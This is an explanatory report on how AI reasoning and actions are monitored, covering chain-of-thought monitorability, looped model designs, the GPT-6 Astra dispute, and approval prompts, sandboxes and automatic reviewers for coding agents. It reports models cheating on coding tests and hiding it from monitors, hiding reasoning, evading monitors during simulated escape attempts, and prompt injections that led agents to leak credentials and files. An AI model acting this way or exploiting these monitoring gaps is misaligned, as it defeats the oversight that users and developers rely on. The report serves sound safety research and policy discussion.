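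A smaller model at high effort could match a larger one at low effort and be easier to monitor, but it needed more computation. OpenAI calls this extra computation a monitorability tax. The tax can also be expressed as lost capability, as in Leike's conversion between accuracy and computation. If the developer instead used the extra computation to let the large model reason for longer, the large model would be slightly more capable than the small one but harder to monitor.

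The tax that Baker and colleagues describe affects training, because the developer forgoes a method that might have improved the model. Choosing a smaller model makes every task more expensive for as long as the model is in use. A developer who doesn't reward the reasoning and also picks the smaller model faces both drawbacks.

OpenAI's measurements give only a rough estimate of the second cost. OpenAI trained each model once, and the medium-sized one was out of line with the others, which may be an accident of that training run. Many of the points in the comparison were interpolated between the effort levels that OpenAI measured. The benchmarks resembled the training tasks, so the trade-off may differ for unfamiliar work. OpenAI also left out delay, although a small model that writes many more tokens may take longer to finish. The bank could probably wait another minute for a decision about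 an account, but that might be too long for a customer on the telephone.

Another option that takes less computation is to question the agent after it has finished, and only in the cases that someone wants to inspect. OpenAI asked models questions such as "Did you do something sketchy?" while their earlier reasoning was still in context. This improved monitorability, especially when the models had reasoned briefly at first. The new chain of thought was more informative to the monitor than the answer that followed it. OpenAI had tried only a few kinds of questions and called the results preliminary.

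Training for capability doesn't always make a model harder to monitor. In two of OpenAI's frontier training runs, monitorability rose during the first steps of reinforcement learning and then changed little. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) studies the same effect in training that rewards only checkable answers. It uses OpenAI's monitorability score and adds a test of whether the model's answer depends on the reasoning it wrote. During such a rise, a developer gets both better answers and more readable reasoning from the same computation. Two runs can't show whether this will hold for much larger ones. In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several properties that make AI systems monitorable were weakening.

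### Rewarding reasoning for being informative

If penalising bad thoughts teaches a model to hide them, a developer might instead reward the chain of thought for revealing what the model is about to do, whether good or bad. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, did this without using a monitor. For each prompt, the model writes several chains of thought, each followed by an output. The reward for chain of thought zᵢ with output oᵢ is

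rᵢ = (1 / |oᵢ|) · [ log p(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log( average over k of p(oᵢ | x, zₖ) ) ]

Here x is the prompt, |oᵢ| is the length of the output, and the average is over all the chains of thought for that prompt. If an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain of thought and 0.4 on average, the bracketed term is log 2, or about 0.69. If the output is equally likely after every chain of thought, the reward is zero because the chain of thought reveals nothing about the output. Anwar and colleagues concentrate the training on the least informative chains of thought, so that the model can't raise its average reward by improving those that were already clear.

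A model could also earn this reward by writing its chain of thought in a code that only it can decode. To discourage this, a second term penalises the model for changing which outputs follow from a given chain of thought. The model avoids this penalty if its sentences keep roughly the meaning they had before training. This doesn't rule out a code, but it reduces the reward for inventing one.

Developers want shorter reasoning because it saves money. In one test, Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B to reason briefly, which cut its chains of thought on hard science questions from an average of 71 sentences to 24. The combined grade on Emmons and colleagues' scales for coverage and legibility fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. Training for monitorability then recovered 56% of the lost grade while keeping 80% of the token savings. On the AIME mathematics problems, it recovered only 24% of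 the lost grade and kept 73% of the savings. Accuracy stayed the same or improved on AIME and on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test.

They also started from a small coding model that had already learned to cheat on visible tests and conceal the cheating from a monitor. They used hidden tests to identify the correct solutions.

| Model | Cheated | Correct | Cheating caught | Honest attempts flagged | Tokens of reasoning |
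|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training for monitorability | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% | 53 |
| After, with the penalty on changed meanings | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% | 237 |
| After, without that penalty | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% | 359 |
| Reward for length alone | 64.4% | 26.5% | 3.9% | 3.0% | 233 |

With the penalty, the model cheated far less and solved over four times as many problems, and the monitor caught more of the remaining cheating. The model's reasoning was also more than four times as long, but the last row shows that length alone explains little of the improvement. The model could apparently already write correct code, and training made it use the reasoning that led to correct code more often.

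The model was less capable without the penalty. About 69% of its attempts were neither correct nor counted as cheating, compared with 25% with the penalty. This loss would not show in the usual monitorability score, g-mean². Multiplying the average rates in the table gives a score of about 0.44 without the penalty and 0.36 with it, although the version without the penalty solved fewer than half as many problems and set off five times as many false alarms. A developer who chose on monitorability alone would pick the less useful model.

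For models that nobody had deliberately damaged, the gains are smaller and the main drawback is extra text. Anwar and colleagues used Du and colleagues' method to count the chains of thought in which at least one passage mattered to the answer. On hard science questions, the share rose from 41.9% to 45.5% under the looser of two settings, well within the margin of error, while the average length grew from 71 to 115 sentences. On ethical questions, the share rose by 3 to 8 points while the chains of thought roughly doubled in length. The results were better on three sets of harmful requests, where monitors predicted more accurately whether a small DeepSeek model would comply, and the reasoning became slightly shorter.

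An earlier paper by the same group, *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026), combined the informativeness reward with a penalty from a monitor during ordinary training. Small models trained on the task alone, or on the task and the monitor's penalty, ended up cheating on coding tests. Those that also received the informativeness reward cheated little and remained easy to monitor. If developers could rely on this result, they could get the improvement that Baker and colleagues recommend giving up. However, the models had at most eight billion parameters, and the tasks were short programming exercises.

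*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* also shows why the method can't guarantee that monitoring will work. The chain of thought has to carry information about the output, but even when it does, the monitor may fail to extract that information or draw the wrong conclusion from it. Anwar and colleagues accept that no training objective can ensure that a model won't learn to manipulate its reasoning, and they don't know whether the gains survive further training or deliberate attempts at evasion. They haven't yet applied the method to agents that take many steps, where sampling and scoring the alternatives at each step would take much more computation.

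## GPT-6 Astra and reasoning that is not written down

Rewards and penalties on the chain of thought affect only what a model writes. A model also computes between words, using internal numbers that people can't read. In September 2026, a dispute began over whether OpenAI had built its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, to do more of its reasoning this way.

Most language models are transformers, which pass each token through a stack of layers once and then output the next token. The number of layers is fixed, so the model can do only a limited number of steps in sequence before it has to write something. If a problem needs more steps, the model can write down an intermediate result and run the stack again with that result in its context. A model with 100 layers can run at most 100 layers in sequence for one token, but up to 50,000 over 500 tokens of reasoning.

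The machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka gives an example in a September 2026 article on Astra. Asked for two numbers that add up to 10 and multiply to 21, a model tries 5 and 5, finds that the product is 25, and moves on to 3 and 7. Writing down the failed attempt helps the model and shows a reader what the model tried.

So making a model reason for longer also gave its monitors more to read. Korbak (2025) of OpenAI, in the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, treated this as luck that might not last. Transformers have to write out their reasoning on difficult tasks, and they struggle to leave things out even when told to. Korbak listed four threats to this readable reasoning, including a shift towards reasoning in internal numbers, training pressure, and drift away from readable English.

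### More computation between words

Recurrent depth, also called looping, lets a model compute for longer without writing more. It works in four steps:

1. The model turns the latest token into a list of numbers. In some designs, a few ordinary layers process the list first.
2. A block of layers transforms the numbers.
3. The model feeds the result back into the same block, either a fixed number of times or until another pass would barely change the prediction.
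4. The model uses the final numbers to choose the next token.

Only the last step produces text. The intermediate results stay as numbers, which some researchers call neuralese. A looped model can still write a chain of thought, but it can do more computation before writing each word.

If a model has a layers before the loop, b layers inside it and c layers after it, and goes round the loop r times, the number of layers it applies for each token is

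a + r · b + c

The table applies this to three models that Raschka describes. Geiping and colleagues built the last one for *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025).

| Model | Layers before, inside and after the loop | Passes | Layers applied per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanbeige4.2-3B | 0, 22, 0 | 2 | 44 |
| Ouro-Thinking 2.6B | 0, 48, 0 | 4 | 192 |
| Geiping and colleagues' model | 2, 4, 2 | 8 | 36 |
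| The same model | 2, 4, 2 | 64 | 260 |

Geiping and colleagues varied the number of passes during training, so whoever runs the model can choose how long it computes before each token. The model's scores on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, levelled off after about eight passes, but its scores on school mathematics and programming kept improving with more.

### What looping saves

Looping saves memory. Nanbeige stores 22 layers and applies 44, so it needs about half as much memory for its layers as a model with 44 different ones. But it does about as much computation as that larger model. Looping saves computation only if the looped model performs better than an ordinary model that uses as much computation.

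Estimates of that saving vary widely. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model*, cites unnamed studies in which looped models matched standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. Raschka summarises a stricter comparison, *SMELT* (2026), which gave both kinds of model the same computation per token, number of parameters and memory for earlier tokens. Looped models that ran the middle half of their layers twice needed an estimated 6.8% to 18% less training computation to reach the same prediction error.

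Under Leike's conversion, a developer who refused to use looping would face a tax of 7% to 22% on *SMELT*'s figures and 100% to 900% on Kahn's. *SMELT*'s figures are more credible because its comparison held the other resources roughly equal. But they may understate the value of looping for reasoning. Raschka describes another experiment in which reusing layers improved multi-step mathematics but did not increase the number of facts a model could store.

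Neither Kahn nor Raschka gives an efficiency figure for Astra. Raschka thinks looping probably helped a little but attributes most of Astra's improvement to better training methods and data.

### The report and the reply

About two days before Astra's release, the technology publication The Information reported that the model used recurrent depth, citing a person with knowledge of its development. According to the extracts in *Astra is hard to monitor*, a LessWrong essay from the same month, the report said the technique was not necessarily a significant problem for Astra, but that people, including some inside OpenAI, were concerned about what would happen if developers took it further.

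Safety researchers were alarmed. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* quotes Ryan Greenblatt as writing that this "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, wrote that if the report was true, the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Kahn that investigators had relied on chains of thought to reconstruct a July incident in which several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face on their own initiative. Several of the experts Kahn cites worried less about Astra itself than that other companies might copy and extend the technique.

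Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied within hours that the "depth of the computation graph" in OpenAI's frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". This depth is the longest sequence of steps a model carries out before it writes a token. Pachocki called the reporting confused but, as Gizmodo pointed out, did not deny that Astra used recurrent depth.

The reply reassured some critics. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, who had first called the news "very bad if true", now described the change as apparently only a minor increase in hidden computation. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was not too worried about a model with twice as many effective layers as GPT-4, but he saw a severe risk of a slippery slope towards many more loops.

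If GPT-4 had 100 layers (an invented figure), Pachocki's bound would allow Astra at most 200 layers of computation per token. The bound rules out the case that would have worried people most, in which a model loops through its layers a hundred times before writing a word. But it doesn't confirm that Astra loops, because, as Raschka notes, a model with twice as many ordinary layers would also satisfy it. It also doesn't show how much depth OpenAI has added since GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's immediate predecessor, because Pachocki compared Astra with GPT-4, which dates from 2023.

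### Whether OpenAI held the technique back

Kahn reports that Pachocki and several other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of looping so that Astra's reasoning would remain legible. If so, OpenAI accepted lower performance from a commercial frontier model in exchange for legibility.

Pachocki's own post supports this less directly. It gives the bound on depth and describes OpenAI's commitment to monitoring the chain of thought, but doesn't present either as the reason for the other. *Astra is hard to monitor* states only a belief that OpenAI is using far less recurrent depth than it could, partly to protect the chain of thought.

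Developers also have an engineering reason to limit the number of passes. Nanbeige's developers chose two because more passes brought only small gains, slowed training and made it less stable. If OpenAI found the same, it might have stopped at a similar depth without considering monitors.

Readability was therefore probably one of OpenAI's motives, but whether pursuing it reduced Astra's performance is unknown. Any loss depends on how much additional passes would have improved Astra. Nanbeige's results suggest they would have helped very little, while Geiping and colleagues' model kept improving at mathematics and programming well beyond two passes. Both models have only about three billion parameters, so neither is a good guide to Astra.

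### Work done without writing

Pachocki's bound limits how many steps a model can take before each token, but not how much it can achieve in those steps. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how much models can achieve by asking them to solve mathematics problems without writing any working. It rated each problem's difficulty by how long a strong competition student would need to solve it.

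The Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网), in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), reports AISI's results from December. Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes. No model AISI had tested earlier could solve problems that would take longer than about 6 minutes.

AISI's first estimate for Astra, in September, was about 30 minutes. *Astra is hard to monitor* calculates that a model of Astra's general ability would have reached only 5 to 9 minutes if earlier trends had continued. AISI warned at the time that its estimate might be too high because Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. The December figure could be too high for the same reason. Outsiders can't easily check, because OpenAI doesn't offer the public a version of Astra with its written reasoning turned off.

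A jump from 6 to 40 minutes doesn't contradict Pachocki, because the minutes measure a student's time, and a problem that takes a student seven times as long may not need seven times as many layers. A better-trained model may also do more with each layer. But if the result is roughly right, a model's ability to reason without writing down its steps can increase several times over while its depth stays within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

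This makes a chain of thought weak evidence about more of the bank's judgements. If Astra's ability in mathematics carries over to verifying companies, these could include most judgements that take a clerk a few minutes.

### Control over what the model writes

A model that needs to write its reasoning might still be able to choose what to leave out. OpenAI tested this in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* (March 2026) by giving 13 reasoning models more than 13,000 tasks, each with an instruction about the chain of thought, such as to use only lowercase letters or avoid certain keywords. The frontier models complied in 0.1% to 15.4% of cases. They often wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, then kept breaking it.

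OpenAI found this lack of control reassuring, since a model that can't avoid a word in its reasoning when asked would probably struggle to hide a plan there. Control also fell when models reasoned for longer and when they had more reinforcement learning. In one open model, it fell more than tenfold during training.

Astra broke this pattern. In chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, it followed such instructions 60.9% of the time, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so 16.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 Thinking only 1.7%. These figures cover a single range of lengths, so they aren't directly comparable with the March scores. Korbak, who was investigating the cause at OpenAI, reported that Astra's control had increased during reinforcement learning, which had not happened with earlier models.

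According to ifeng, AISI's December tests also showed that recent models were better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, but still had difficulty sustaining this over tens of thousands of words. AISI had explicitly told the models what to omit, so the tests measured whether they could do so on request, not how often they do it in normal use.

In the system card for Astra, the model's safety report, OpenAI says it found no evidence that the model could hide reasoning inside ordinary-looking text. It infers that the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. It also acknowledges, based mostly on tests that told the model to evade its chain-of-thought monitors, that models of Astra's class could do so under adversarial conditions. The company calls the decline in monitorability serious in Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*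 (2026).

*Astra is hard to monitor* disputes OpenAI's inference. A harmful task may require written reasoning that doesn't have to look suspicious, so the tasks at risk may include more than those a model can do without writing down its reasoning.

The loss would matter less if monitors could rely on actions alone. According to the same essay, OpenAI's monitors that saw only actions did better with Astra than with Sol. But in AISI's least protected simulated environment, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's escape attempts succeeded without triggering a monitor that read only actions, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the 45% figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused. The monitor caught nearly all the attempts that required the most complicated actions.

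### Capability as the cause

OpenAI says models become harder to monitor mainly because they become more capable. In *An Alien Mind*, an essay published three days after Astra's release, Pachocki (2026) wrote that the company's ability to rely on the chain of thought was "progressively diminishing", and gave three reasons. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and because developers have to supervise those messages, it is harder to keep training pressure off the reasoning. Models are also better at manipulating their own reasoning, and better pretraining lets them do more without writing their reasoning down.

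In November, OpenAI published a study of these causes, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang, Pachocki and colleagues. It examined two substitutes for monitorability, which were how much a model can do without a chain of thought and how well it can control one. The first increased as the base model's perplexity fell. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text of N tokens:

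exp( −(1/N) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₍<i₎) )

Here p(xᵢ | x₍<i₎) is the probability the model gives to each token after reading the tokens before it. A model that gives every correct token a probability of ¼ has a perplexity of 4, and one that gives each ½ has a perplexity of 2. A plausible reason for the link with unwritten reasoning is that published text often skips steps. To predict the answer that follows a calculation, for example, a model has to do some of the calculation internally.

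*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, by draganover (2026), compiles further evidence for this link and asks every frontier developer to publish the relationship for its own models, as OpenAI has.

If better prediction is the main cause, keeping a model legible would mean giving up the improvement that makes each new base model worth building. That is a much larger sacrifice than the 7% to 22% more training computation that a developer might need to avoid looping. A developer could instead use a smaller model that reasons at greater length, and accept the monitorability tax that OpenAI measured in 2025, but only if a small enough model can do the task.

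The capability explanation doesn't account for all the facts. *Astra is hard to monitor* notes that the decline was larger than earlier trends implied, and that Astra's design changed at the same time as its capability. Control over the chain of thought doesn't closely follow capability either. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an older Google model, has more of this control than any current model.

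OpenAI's own study, by Wang, Pachocki and colleagues, also found that some architectural changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought. Pachocki had written in September that the negative trend was "not contingent on architecture changes", but both statements can be true if looping adds to a decline that would have happened anyway. The study links models' control over their chain of thought to reinforcement learning and to training on text from other models. Developers may be able to change both without giving up a better base model, and OpenAI has said it is looking for ways to reverse the increase in control.

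Raschka argues for worrying less, because stronger models make fewer mistakes and backtrack less, so their reasoning is naturally shorter. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model than Sol, uses 80% more tokens to reach similar performance, and Raschka doubts that anyone considers Sol much less interpretable for that reason. But OpenAI's 2025 study *Monitoring Monitorability* found that longer chains of thought are typically easier to monitor, so Luna may be easier to monitor than Sol even if users haven't noticed.

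Experiments have not settled whether internal loops shorten the written reasoning. Raschka describes an experiment in which a one-billion-parameter model fed its final internal state for each token into the computation of the next. The model wrote shorter solutions to mathematics problems without losing accuracy, but the effect disappeared after the developers trained it to follow instructions.

A direct test would train two models, one with loops and one without, on the same data with the same amount of computation, and compare how much each can do without writing out its reasoning. Astra can't provide this comparison because too much else changed.

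The decline also extends beyond OpenAI. In May 2026, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues at AISI) drew on 25 expert interviews to describe how the foundations of AI oversight were likely to erode. AISI later tested frontier models and found some of this erosion happening faster than it had expected (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026).

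### What developers had agreed to

Adler's remark about a red line implied that developers had already ruled out techniques like this. The nearest thing to such an agreement is *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, July 2025), a joint paper by authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other organisations. Pachocki was one of those authors, as Constantin (2026) notes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*.

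The paper called the chance to monitor reasoning in human language "fragile" and recommended more research and investment in monitoring alongside other safety methods. It also asked frontier developers to consider how their decisions affect monitorability and, according to Constantin, to report on this. A developer could consider how recurrent depth affects monitorability, adopt it anyway, and still comply.

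OpenAI did much of what the paper recommended. It measured Astra's monitorability, reported that it had declined even though this reflected badly on its own product, and gave outside testers early access. But the public learned about the architecture from a leak, and Pachocki's post gave only a bound on the architecture's depth.

### A shared limit

Much of the case for a firmer agreement is about competition. A developer that adds more loops gets all of the efficiency gain, while the loss of oversight affects everyone. *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that if deeper models work better, no company will stay at low depth for long unless its rivals do too. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project urged Pachocki to organise an industry-wide standard, which would need "thoughtful technical specifications" as well as political will. Several OpenAI employees also called for a commitment across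 companies.

Delay could make an agreement harder to reach. The safety researcher Alex Mallen warned that groups of agents might start exchanging messages in neuralese because it is more efficient, and that companies would then have to give up a lot to return to language. Outside investigators would lose the most, since they often have little besides the transcripts to work from.

Some objectors think the chain of thought is the wrong thing to protect. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI called it too fragile to be a long-term safeguard and argued that coordinating around it would give false reassurance. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied that the eventual failure of a useful method is no reason to break it before there is a replacement. Another OpenAI employee, who posts as roon, predicted that monitors reading a model's internal numbers would outperform chain-of-thought monitors within a year.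 Greenblatt thought this could happen, mainly because the chain of thought would by then have lost nearly all its value.

Shavit's argument is stronger for now, because a temporary limit can still be useful, but deciding what to limit is the harder problem.

A cap on depth would be the simplest to define, because an auditor with access to a model's design could count the steps. Pachocki's factor of two already has this form. On current evidence, a cap near that level might also reduce performance only slightly. It would prevent models from reasoning at great length without writing it down, but AISI's results suggest that their ability to reason without writing can still increase a great deal under such a cap.

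A cap on what a model can work out without writing down its reasoning, such as a maximum number of student-minutes on AISI's test, would address the actual concern more directly. But it could forbid a better base model regardless of how its developer built it, and companies would resist that far more strongly. A contaminated test could also give the wrong result about whether a model exceeds the cap.

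The companies could instead agree on how reliably monitors must catch misbehaviour, and let each developer choose its methods. Micah Carroll of OpenAI favours shared bounds on monitorability, and expects monitorability to become a major bottleneck for responsible developers. This approach would reward training like that of Anwar and colleagues, though their results showed that the model with the best monitoring score can be less useful. Monitors can also miss things that no test covers.

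Someone needs to check any of these limits. The policy analyst Dean Ball argued that the September dispute showed the need for legally established audits, because people were arguing over technical claims on social media with almost no reliable information. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki called for widely mandated safety requirements that auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. In *Suspicious Minds*, Winter (2026) argues that advances in capability must not reduce people's ability to scrutinise AI. AISI has offered to help companies develop common practices, but in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) it says it isn't seeking to impose requirements.

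Until there is a common standard, each company sets its own. OpenAI promises in Astra's system card that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that its models are aligned. The card doesn't specify the limit, so outsiders can't tell how close Astra is to it.

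## Human approval of single actions

As a model's written reasoning becomes less informative, its overseers depend more on controlling its actions. The simplest control is to make the agent ask a person for approval before any action that could do harm. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, launched with this design because it runs on the user's own computer, where a bad command can delete files or leak passwords. An approval gate uses almost no computation, but it takes time and attention from the person who must answer.

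Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes Claude Code's original default, which let it read files freely but required the user's permission before it changed a file or ran a command, except for a few commands known to be safe. When a command needs approval, the harness shows it to the user and runs it only if the user agrees. Otherwise, the agent has to find another way or stop. In OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, users can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the whole session, according to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*.

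*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) finds the same logic on several agent platforms, where the agent pauses before a consequential action and resumes only after an explicit, recorded decision. The record shows an auditor what the agent asked to do and that someone agreed, but not whether that person understood the request.

Approval prompts often don't contain enough information to judge the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code is in that file to run. Most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, which *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) rates as the least informative format it surveyed.

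### How people answer

Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). By June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts switched off. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's internal users allowed every command beginning with "python", which permits almost anything.

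People approve fewer single actions as they gain experience. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic infers that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch for problems.

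That is plausible, but many interruptions have little to do with safety. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). Another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Longer turns also give users more time to interrupt, which could account for part of the increase.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*. Of those who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. In addition, 69.2% said they interrupted or redirected agents during the work, and 52.3% said they checked the result at the end. These figures are self-reported, and Salerno and colleagues think the share who have become less careful is probably an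 underestimate.

### How many errors approval catches

A 97% approval rate could mean that people have stopped checking, but a perfectly attentive user would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. To measure attention, researchers have to include requests that people should refuse, as two experiments did in August 2026.

In the first study, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for coding sessions without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline is called approval fatigue, meaning people pay less attention to each request as requests pile up. After 50 or more prompts, the record would show human consent to about 95% of the dangerous commands.

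Fatigue explains only part of the result, since most testers approved the command even early on. The testers had nothing of their own at risk in the test environment, so developers might be more careful with their own code. Anthropic also published the study to justify replacing the prompts with automatic review.

People did better in the second experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through 18 everyday actions. Seven of these went beyond the task, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions, or 68% if we exclude a phone call to confirm a flight, which nearly everyone approved. They also refused about 6% of the actions the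 task required, so approval can reduce the work an agent completes as well as delay it.

Several differences could explain the better result. Yan's participants answered only 18 prompts, in plain language, and supervising the assistant was their whole job. More than a third of the requests deserved refusal, whereas a working developer may see hundreds of harmless requests in a row.

Yan also had some participants set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. These participants blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than those who approved every action. For 114 of the 140 rules, they chose to have the assistant ask each time, and then approved two-thirds of its overreaching requests. Yan added participants to this group after random assignment had ended, which may have affected the comparison.

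Evidence from real use covers only failures. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that failures of user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative; some reports involved both. Users don't file reports when a prompt prevents damage, so these figures can't show how often approval works.

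Asking a human reviewer to approve more actions can make an agent less safe if the reviewer's attention runs out. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches this conclusion by modelling a reviewer who tires with each request. Under the safest policy in the model, the agent asks for approval of some risky actions and takes others without asking, so that the reviewer has attention left for the worst ones. The paper did not test this on people.

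### Forty requests an hour

Suppose an agent asks for permission 40 times during an hour of work, and the user takes 15 seconds to answer each request. The answers add ten minutes, so the job takes 70 minutes instead of 60. Anthropic says Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. At the same rate of requests, a user would spend more than three hours answering them for 20 hours of agent work.

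The requests also arrive about every 90 seconds, so the user can hardly concentrate on anything else. With seven such agents running at once, answering their requests would take all of the user's time.

An agent can wait far longer for the user to see a request than the user takes to answer it. If the user goes to a 45-minute meeting, the agent works for a minute and a half, then sits idle until the user returns. If the user looks at the screen every ten minutes, the agent gets one answer per visit, and an hour's work takes nearly seven hours. An agent left running overnight stops at the first request. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes a drawback of the default prompts, which is that users can't start a large task and walk away.

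The time spent on answers for each dangerous request the user stops is

s / (q · d)

where s is the time per answer, q is the share of requests that are dangerous, and d is the share of those that the user refuses. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous (an invented figure) and the user catches all of them, each catch takes about four hours of answering. At the 13.6% that Anthropic measured, it takes about 31 hours. That could still be worthwhile if the command would have deleted a company's customer database, but not if it would have overwritten a file with a backup.

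### Sandboxes

A sandbox is a boundary that the operating system enforces around the agent. The agent can change files only in certain folders and connect only to approved servers. It needs no permission for anything it does inside the boundary, and enforcement doesn't depend on a person staying alert.

Claude Code's sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*. In the example, that would leave six or seven requests an hour, which would take less than two minutes in total to answer. Trębacz and colleagues report that 9,280 of an illustrative sample of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI stayed within the sandbox.

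A sandbox can also stop actions that a user would approve. In an exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that included an instruction to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. The agent sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instruction came from the user, the agent and its automatic checks had no sign that it was malicious. Anthropic concluded that the only reliable defence was to keep the credentials out of the agent's reach and block the outgoing connection.

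In return, nobody reviews actions inside the sandbox before they happen, and the agent can still ruin the files it is allowed to edit or leak data through an approved connection. In one case, an attacker hid instructions and an access key in a file that Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, was going to read. The agent used the key to upload the user's files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The sandbox allowed the upload because Anthropic's servers were on the approved list.

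Isolation can even make an agent harder to audit. Cowork originally ran inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that protected the real one, and companies' security software couldn't monitor what happened inside. Administrators could retrieve logs afterwards but couldn't watch the agent live.

### Automatic review

When a sandbox doesn't cover an action, a second model can review it in place of the user. In Claude Code, the reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations, which might persuade the reviewer to approve, and its tool results, which might contain an attacker's instructions. A quick first check flags anything suspicious, and a slower second check reasons about the flagged actions. If the reviewer blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer alternative. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the harness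 goes back to asking the user for approval.

In tests, this reviewer blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, though with so few cases the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. It might, for example, treat a request to tidy up a code change as permission to overwrite the project's history.

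At OpenAI, the reviewer approved 713 of the 720 sampled actions that left the sandbox. The agent found safer alternatives to four of the seven refused actions, so only three requests reached the user. At that rate, the agent in the example would send the user a request about once every six hours.

Automatic review also did better than people on the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, blocking 89% of them. In real use, among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automatic review contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested. This evidence is weaker because users had chosen between the two, perhaps for different kinds of work, and a model graded the harm. Anthropic made automatic review the default for most Claude Code subscribers in August 2026, but still advised people to check high-stakes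 changes to live systems themselves.

Participants in Yan's third group shared approval with a model, which let eight harmless actions through and left them the other ten, including all seven that overreached. They blocked 53.9% of the overreaching actions, not much less than participants who answered all 18 prompts.

When review is fully automatic, no person approves the action, and users lose a regular reminder of what the agent is doing. The record may be more detailed, because a person usually just clicks a button, while according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, Codex's reviewer gives a reason for each decision. But a model's stated reason may not reflect how it decided. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that an agent hiding its intentions could make its request look harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't check its actions.

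### Reviewing results and plans

The user can also let the agent finish and then check its work. The agent never waits for approval, and the user can judge a complete change instead of isolated commands. This suits programming because version control, which stores earlier copies of the code, lets the user undo most mistakes. Claude Code's automatic reviewer skips edits within the project for this reason.

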